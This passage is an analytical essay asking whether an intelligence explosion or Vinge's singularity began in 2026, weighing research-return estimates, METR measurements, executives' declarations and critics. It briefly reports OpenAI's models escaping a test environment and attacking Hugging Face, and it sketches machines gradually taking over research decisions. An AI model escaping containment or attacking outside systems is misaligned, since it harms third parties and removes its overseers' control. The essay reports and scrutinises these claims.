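The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports their finding that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The history of chips shows that this could be true with r well above 1, so the finding makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

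All these estimates share a weakness because they come from years in which companies kept buying chips, while the model holds chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If a company stopped adding compute, it might soon use up the improvements that work at its current size, and r would be lower than estimated. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger models because those were the models they were building.

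### The supply of chips

Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks, and the most likely one in AI research is compute for experiments. Researchers have to test ideas for better models, and hiring a million more researchers doesn't reduce the compute each test needs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily companies swap one input for another when prices change. If it is above 1, clever researchers can get by with fewer chips, and an r above 1 is enough for a runaway. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits useful research no matter how many AI researchers there are. A runaway would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff could set one off,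 which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

One estimate uses wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 data points. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. These figures give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

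But the companies' models were also growing, and experiments on larger models take more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at about zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The data are too poor to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same throughout, but it may well have changed.

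Eth and Davidson respond to the shortage by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from small models, because testing an idea at the size of the newest model takes as much compute as before, however efficient the algorithms are. Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and think there are possible ways around both problems.

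Human labour could also run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces people in research, leaving aside the chips needed for experiments. Better software gets more AI work out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, getting more work out of each chip eventually stops speeding up research if that share doesn't fall fast enough. For example, if AI cannot do a fifth of a researcher's work, the researcher would be only five times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly.

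METR's investigators saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the following twelve months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigators changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

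### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

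METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, used harder tasks and showed much faster growth, which the title of a commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, put at about tenfold a year. The commentary predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and could make that shift only once. The faster growth may therefore reflect this shift, even though it looks like the effect of AI improving AI.

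By May 2026, METR considered measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had reached that level. The test can show that progress was fast up to then, but not whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since.

OpenAI's published figures for real research are much lower than the benchmark results. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, without human help, the company's models finished only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, the models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement by July. From benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

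Naam admits that the two sets of tasks are different. His figures are good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a research programme alone, which would require completing long chains of such tasks without an uncaught mistake. They are weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up research, because an assistant that needs correcting every quarter of an hour can still save a researcher a lot of time.

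### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how they rate work could account for part of the rise. Naam notes that even on these ratings, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it autonomously. The index also does not measure speed, and a company can hand over a quarter of its research without getting results any faster.

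In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents' difficulty was in judging what counts as a good answer.

Estimates of how much AI tools speed up work come mostly from the people who use them, and these estimates are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the programmers believed the tools had helped. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey had too small a sample, used poorly chosen questions, and provided little evidence about risk. By October, employees who used the most capable internal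 model were claiming to be about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence too, because people had answered informal polls with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the amount of code produced instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions Kwa calculated that AI tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an older one, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

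### Anthropic's doubled pace

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident in this judgment than before because its models were starting to reach the top scores on the tests it relied on.

METR's report of November 5 seems to contradict that because it makes a different comparison. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the company's earlier progress, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. On that assumption, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast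 as it would otherwise have been, which is still less than double.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which METR named. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR's wider range, which allows for such doubts, is 1.3 to 3 times. However, METR ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute.

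The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models could argue for a single jump in 2026, with the pace unchanged before and after. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to support. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also noted METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

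### A loop that amplifies and a loop that runs

A self-improvement loop can double the pace of AI research and still be unable to sustain itself, so a doubled pace does not necessarily mean a runaway has started.

Suppose that chips and staff bring one unit of progress, and that this makes AI better at research by enough to bring a further k units. Those bring k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

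1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the company advances twice as fast as it would without the loop. It keeps that pace as long as it adds chips and staff at the usual rate, and slows down when it stops adding them. The loop can keep going on its own only if k reaches 1.

METR's figures imply an AI contribution of 1.6 times, which corresponds to a k of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it assumes that k is constant and that its effects have had time to build up.

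Cunningham and colleagues got a similar answer with a different method. They used the relation between compute and ECI scores to estimate that doubling a company's software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points also double the company's research, or add roughly 15 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become about 15 per cent more productive when they switched.

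To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was uncertain whether AI helped at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling the software would increase research by only about half. With chips and staff fixed, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before, and k would be a little under 0.6.

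They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, and they thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high. However, this conclusion depends on the estimate of r. Their threshold is for an r of 1, but if software has been improving tenfold a year, r is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, and a gain of 9 per cent would already be enough. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising as the models improve, so a loop that was too weak in September 2026 could be strong enough later.

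Naam thought the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. A loop that weak would speed up progress by 11 to 25 per cent. He wrote this in September. METR's later results come from a different company, and only the very bottom of their range fits his estimate.

### Spurts and narrow runaways

Even if k starts above 1, it might not stay there. If training a model involves two equally expensive jobs and AI can improve only one of them, making that job ten times cheaper nearly halves the total cost, from 2 units to 1.1. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 1.01. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly gets through the work it is good at and progress then slows until the rest is done. Some work also has a limit on how far it can be improved. If software already uses chips at 50 per cent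 of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

A self-improvement loop could also speed up AI research without speeding up progress in most other abilities. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this ability can accelerate while ability at economically useful work does not. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this will happen. On this view, the better learning methods that Patel expects wouldn't be enough, because the data to learn from doesn't exist for most work. Automated researchers couldn't simulate practice at that work either, since they wouldn't know what success looks like in work they don't yet understand. Neither side has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

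A system might improve itself every week but be good only at mathematics, code and training models. This would be a runaway as the equations define it, but not a singularity in Vinge's sense, because people might still be in charge of everything else.

### What would count as evidence

The best test would hold a company's chips and staff fixed and measure how long it takes to halve the compute needed for a given result. To bear on Vinge's concept, that result should be broad and hard to game. If successive halvings took six, five and then four months, the self-improvement loop would be sustaining itself. Longer intervals would be evidence against this, as would a pace that fell back to its old level once a company stopped adding compute.

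Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, so any evidence will probably be less direct. If Anthropic's pace doubled again within a year or so without faster growth in compute, that would be hard to explain with a k that stays around 0.4. If the pace instead stays at about twice the old one for several years, the loop is probably an amplifier.

If AI did far more of the research and progress hardly changed, that would also be evidence against a runaway. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If researchers' time had been the company's main constraint, an increase that large should show up in its results.

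Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, to see which one limits them. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November of how well its models had learned to predict text over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Such figures could make estimates of r much more accurate if companies also disclosed how much compute and research had gone into each improvement.

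## Claims that the singularity has already begun

Between June 2025 and October 2026, several of the best-known people in technology said that the singularity had already begun, though most of them claimed less than the headlines suggested. By late 2026, no company had published the series of ever-shorter intervals that would show AI research sustaining itself.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman then wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, so he thought the takeoff had begun before it existed.

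He believed that a feedback loop in research had started. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he expected the same tools to help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was different from an AI system updating its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) also noted that he was describing researchers who use AI, not fully automated self-improvement.

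He also described two loops outside the laboratory. In one, revenue from AI pays for more data centres. In the other, robots might one day run the mines and factories needed to make more robots. Investment in data centres was already under way in 2025, but the robot loop could start only after people had built perhaps a million humanoid robots by conventional means.

Most of the essay is a forecast. Altman expected AI systems that produce new insights in 2026, robots that can do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He expected people to still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought the singularity would happen "bit by bit", with each new ability amazing everyone and then becoming routine.

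Marcus complained that the essay contradicts itself and never defines its main term. Altman's event horizon metaphor is a good example. Nobody outside a horizon can see past it, yet Altman put humanity beyond it and described the next ten years with some confidence. He may have meant instead that nothing can turn back after crossing a horizon. If so, he was claiming that people were now committed to building superintelligence, which is little evidence of how intelligent the machines of 2025 were.

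### Musk, Hassabis and a podcast

Kahn quotes Elon Musk as saying in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". On July 22 Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Musk was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Musk offered such events as evidence but didn't define "singularity". According to Marcus, Musk had said similar things in 2025 and as far back as 2017, so his view probably didn't depend much on anything that happened in 2026.

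Demis Hassabis was more careful. Shivam dates his remark about the "foothills of the singularity" to May 20, after Google's annual developer conference, while Kahn places it on a Stanford podcast, so he may have used the phrase twice. He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Foothills come before the mountain, so this is a forecast that the singularity is close, and even Marcus called it the "safer" choice of word. (Shivam also counts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among those who declared the singularity, but Huang's claim in March was that AGI had effectively arrived.)

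Altman returned to the subject on the *Relentless* podcast of July 25. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. For the first time in more than a decade, he was wondering what to work on afterwards. He described the singularity more boldly than in his essay but didn't offer a new definition of it.

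Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it. He told Business Insider, as Shivam reports, that only a month earlier Altman had talked of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI will take over a large part of the research in 2028, people were presumably still doing most of it in 2026. Altman could answer that a gentle singularity begins long before machines do most of the work. His two statements would then be consistent, but he would be using "singularity" in a much weaker sense than Russell does.

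### Stripe's January 1

On August 19 Stripe (2026) told its investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Kahn misquotes this as an announcement that "the world had entered the singularity". The original is more modest, because Stripe was explaining an assumption it had chosen to operate on. Stripe distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts" and said it had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies.

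This declaration has the most business data behind it. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up a corporation in Delaware, had more than doubled since January. New sign-ups to Stripe were up 50 per cent on the year before, its biggest jump ever. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Stripe added in its letter that its net revenue had grown 41 per cent in the first half of the year.

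Some of this growth may be specific to Stripe. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware. If its share had been an eighth the year before, its business would have doubled with no increase in the state's total. Stripe acknowledged a similar problem when it wrote that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. A change in the whole economy should also have benefited Stripe's rivals, but MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* contrasts Stripe with Adyen, one of its main competitors.

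Nationally, the number of one-person firms has grown but has not come close to doubling. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20 per cent more of them since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger firms. The institute credits the increase to AI tools that let one person do without employees.

Stripe was also growing quickly before the supposed turning point. When it announced its annual letter for 2025, Stripe reported that businesses on its platform had handled $1.9 trillion that year, up 34 per cent. Payment volume and net revenue are different measures, but even if they were the same, a rise in growth from 34 to 41 per cent would only shorten the doubling time from about 28 months to 24.

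If all of Stripe's figures reflect a change in the world, they would show people starting more companies and earning more from them, with AI as a tool, which fits what Yudkowsky called accelerating change. The letter also invites investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars a year. The world would be 80 per cent of the way there, the letter notes, if everyone produced as much as the average Irish person, and Ireland reached that level without superhuman minds.

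Stripe had reasons to like the idea because it supported the strategy the company was presenting to investors, though that doesn't make the data wrong. In the same letter, Stripe announced its largest acquisition ever, of OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. It also argued that being private was a growing advantage in "the vicissitudes of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this as a sign that Stripe had put off going public indefinitely.

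### What Clark took from Vinge

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the most detailed case that the singularity has already begun on October 17, when he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok. He is also the only person making this claim who quoted Vinge. He published the text of the lecture in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

He told his audience that researchers and science fiction authors had long predicted that AI would speed up science and technology so much that humans would find it hard to keep up. "They call this the singularity," he said, and he believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He said that Vinge had forecast "this" in 1993, and quoted him: "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid."

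Kahn writes that Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity by a pace of science that humans struggle to match, but that definition is Clark's own. Clark quoted Vinge accurately, and the quotation includes the condition that Clark's definition omits.

Vinge first names the cause of the coming change, the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and then asks, "What are the consequences of this event?" The sentence Clark quoted begins Vinge's answer. Clark instead defines the singularity by the consequence, faster progress. By that definition, science speeding up because people have better tools would count as a singularity, which Vinge had specifically ruled out.

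Clark could close the gap by showing that greater-than-human intelligence already exists. He came close to saying that it does the day before the lecture. Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". But he made the remark on a panel about regulation. In the lecture he said that AI was better than the vast majority of software engineers and could automate "aspects" of human labour. Neither claim implies a mind greater than any human's.

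In Clark's view of the near future, people are still in charge. In his Bangkok speech, he introduced himself as a human being, said there was only one of him, and said he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he later asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself at once. He said every human scientist would be able to supervise that many experts on any problem. Vinge would have considered the copies close to weak superhumanity, but he didn't expect humans to keep supervising them.

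Clark's claim is part description and part forecast. He said that the singularity "has now begun", but also told people to expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". By his own definition, most of the event had yet to happen. In May, he had written a fictional story imagining what a good singularity might look like in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). After the lecture, he described an AI company's proof of a conjecture in quantum physics as "an evocative taste of the singularity" in *Import AI 480*, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it had already begun.

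Clark supplied a way to test his claim. For half a century, he said, countries had employed more and more researchers while each produced less. If AI has reversed this, discoveries per researcher should be rising across many sciences. Clark relied on examples instead of such a measurement. They included viruses and drug candidates that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems could operate remotely. These examples show that AI can contribute to many sciences, but not that science as a whole has sped up.

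### The mathematics of 2026

Clark's most impressive examples came from mathematics, where people can check a result without waiting for a clinical trial. By late 2026, they had checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others.

The best established was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one point into another. For example, the formulas

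u = x + y²  and  v = y

turn the point (x, y) into the point (u, v). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch or shrink space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can always undo the change. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and x = u − v², y = v undo it.

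To refute the conjecture, a mathematician needs only one set of formulas that has a constant determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because such formulas can't be reversed. A counterexample may be extremely hard to find, but checking it is mostly routine algebra. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune "It is a big day" after mathematicians had checked it.

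The Navier–Stokes problem was less settled. It asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a mathematical singularity. In his lecture, Clark said only that people had used AI to "propose" a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept it, so nobody could win the prize with a 2026 result before 2028.

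In October OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model, which Kahn says addressed more than 370 open problems. The Next Web reported that month, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that many of the papers came with proofs a computer can check line by line and that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors. A computer check establishes that a proof follows from its premises, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Kahn reports that mathematicians expected to need months, perhaps years, to work through and understand the proofs.

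If all these results hold up, machines have solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians for decades, which is superhuman performance in part of one field. IBM's Deep Blue achieved as much in chess in 1997, and nobody had to discard their models of the world. Mathematics matters far more than chess because so much science depends on it, but in both fields a machine can check its answers unusually easily.

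The backlog of proofs that no one has yet understood also resembles the unabsorbed glut that Vinge expected in a world without superhuman minds. If machines absorbed the results themselves, building new theories on them and choosing the next questions until human mathematicians could only follow, that would be much like the singularity he described, within mathematics.

### Symptoms of approach

Vinge expected people to notice signs before the singularity came. He thought automation would take over higher and higher jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. Ideas would spread ever faster. Other artists would struggle, as science fiction writers already did, to imagine anything that technology wouldn't soon make ordinary. The singularity would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs till the notion becomes a commonplace".

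The record on jobs was mixed in 2026. Programming best fits the idea that productive work is retreating to an elite, since by Clark's account AI had become better at it than most professional programmers. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told the same panel in Bangkok that repetitive work was disappearing and that young people who would once have taken routine professional jobs were serving coffee instead. She still judged the net effect on jobs positive. Marcus described a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehire people. The surge in one-person firms doesn't look like such a retreat, and if anything suggests that more people could run a business without help.

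There is better evidence that novelty wears off quickly. When Vinge started writing, he thought a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Altman describes the same symptom when he writes about wonders becoming routine. Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that computers extending human knowledge was "rapidly going from remarkable to unremarkable".

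Shivam cites figures showing that the time between releases of Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and averaged about 60 in 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a company decides what deserves a new version number and can release smaller improvements more often.

The notion had become common. A payments company was using it to explain its strategy to shareholders, and Clark was presenting it to economists and central bankers. The declarations are among the clearest of Vinge's symptoms, but a notion can spread whether or not it's true. Vinge also gave a warning that applies to anyone who treats the talk as proof. He wrote that when the singularity finally happened, it "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown".

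Vinge already saw most of these symptoms in 1993. Algebra software had taken over some drudgery, ideas were travelling faster, and writers felt a wall across the future. The symptoms can therefore be present for at least thirty years before the event. They would also appear in a world where tools kept improving but no greater-than-human intelligence ever came. The evidence from 2026 shows stronger symptoms, as Vinge would have expected if the singularity were near, but it doesn't show that he would have said it had happened.

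### Can a singularity be gradual?

Vinge imagined that the singularity would arrive abruptly, with the old rules vanishing "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Altman expects a transformation over decades that would feel "impressive but manageable".

In 2003 Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff over decades or longer, so that contrast doesn't settle the matter. "Gradual" can mean a slow approach, in which AI improves for years while people remain the most capable minds overall, or a slow handover, in which greater minds exist and take charge of progress little by little. A slow handover is still Vinge's singularity, whereas he thought the slow approach was already happening when he wrote the essay.

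Suppose that in 2030 people make every important decision about what to research, and that machines more intelligent than any person then take over another tenth of those decisions every two years. By 2050, people would make none of them. Nobody could name the day control passed to the machines, but the world of 2050 would match Vinge's description, and a historian might reasonably say that the singularity began in 2030. The historian would have no reason to say it began in 2026, when AI was helping with research that people directed.

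Altman's essay describes the approach to the singularity and what comes after it as "one smooth curve". If that is true, no date stands out as the beginning, and January 2026 is no better a choice than the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or the first programmable computer.

Altman also remarks that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science almost the same thing as a warning. People on an exponential curve always feel that they are at a critical point, so he thinks the feeling is very bad evidence that they are at one. Altman draws comfort from the observation, but it undermines his claim on the podcast that "this is the moment".

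Altman and Vinge also disagree about whether humans will stay in control. Altman wants companies to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. In a talk in September 2005, he distinguished the growth curves of technology from the "essential" change, which was creativity and intellect beyond that of present-day humans. If Altman's gentle singularity eventually produced such minds and they took over from us, its slow pace wouldn't rule it out as a singularity in Vinge's sense. If people kept directing them, the future would be different from the one Vinge described, and probably better.

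### What the critics deny

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Vinge held the same position, which is a stronger objection to Stripe's and Clark's definitions than any dispute over their data.

Marcus compared the systems of 2026 with Good's ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science mentions three of them: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten. That count may be too low, because Marcus is a skeptic and made it before OpenAI released its papers in October, but a system that met Good's definition ought to pass all ten easily. Marcus also complained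 that none of the people declaring the singularity had defined it, but Clark has since done so in his lecture.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) argue that current AI neither improves itself nor has superior intelligence. They explain that developers fix a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was therefore unchanged afterwards, and people have to train it again to make it more capable.

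Frozen parameters don't rule out runaway improvement, however. Good's machine improves on itself by designing a successor, which it could do without changing its own parameters. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people still start and run each round of improvement. That was true in 2026, but it describes how companies worked at the time and isn't a permanent limit on the technology.

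They also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" us, because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust claims, based on a few results, that AI is generally smarter than people. But Vinge's 2007 definition doesn't require a single scale, because a machine that beat the best humans in every dimension would surpass them however one weighted the abilities.

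Jon Crowcroft, who works on communications systems at the University of Cambridge, thinks the executives are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have done so since they first had compilers. The comparison is fair for the "larval" self-improvement in Altman's essay, but it would not be if the tools determined what to make.

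The suspicion of hype is reasonable, since most of the people who made the claim had something to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), about a month after Clark's lecture. Clark acknowledged the conflict, writing that he was both a narrator of what was happening in AI and one of the people causing it. His motives are a reason to check his evidence, and he at least gave enough detail for others to do so.

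James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only outside expert in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. He said the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". But losing control of a machine doesn't prove that it is more intelligent than its makers, since computer viruses have escaped their creators' control for decades. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

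### A threshold nobody can feel

The best reply from people who say the singularity has begun is that those inside it might not notice. Nick Bostrom made this point by comparing them to someone falling into a black hole, and Vinge had accepted something similar for the case where the superhuman being consists of humanity and its networks. Altman may have had a related idea when he wrote that ChatGPT was, "in some big sense", already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, since hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day.

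This is a good answer to critics who say that life in 2026 felt too normal for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one had begun, because life would feel just as normal if it hadn't. Bostrom didn't use it as evidence either. He thought AI showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because the systems of 2026 still couldn't keep learning after training.

The black hole analogy also suggests a way to find out. An astronaut can't feel the horizon, but she can calculate where it is from the black hole's mass and compare that with her own position to tell whether she has crossed it. For a black hole with the mass of four million suns, roughly that of the one at the centre of our galaxy, the horizon is about 12 million kilometres from the centre.

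Nobody has a formula like that for intelligence, but people can ask who chooses the research and who is better at it. Shivam describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a problem in AI safety to a group of Claude agents. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. The agents closed 97 per cent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models still fell well short in judging which goals to pursue.

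## Whether the future becomes unpredictable

Vinge called the event a singularity because he expected it to make forecasts unreliable. In 1993 he described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought hard science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set stories millions of years ahead, but by the 1990s, he thought, even an empire of a few planets belonged to a time after humans.

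Vinge had struggled to write about smarter-than-human characters himself. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence. He thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on how to reason about smarter minds, quotes his account of trying something similar and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

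Campbell slightly overstated the problem. An author can portray a mind that is only faster than a human's by spending a month on an idea that the character has in a second. Extra time doesn't help with a character whose thoughts the author could never have. Vinge calls the first kind of mind weak superhumanity and the second strong superhumanity.

### Predicting a stronger chess player

The argument for unpredictability is that a lesser mind can't foresee what a greater one will do. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, whose moves nobody could predict without playing chess at its level. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a reference website that carried much of his work, explains that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's move could make that move themselves, and would therefore play at least as well.

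The argument is sound, but it establishes less than Vinge wanted. It rules out predicting every move, but a beginner can still guess the obvious ones, such as the recapture of a queen. If he guesses right four times in five and the guesses are independent, his chance of predicting all of Deep Blue's moves in a forty-move game is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500, yet he can be practically certain that Deep Blue will beat him.

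Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think it is to choose each legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for any single move are therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought was bad, you suspect that you have missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

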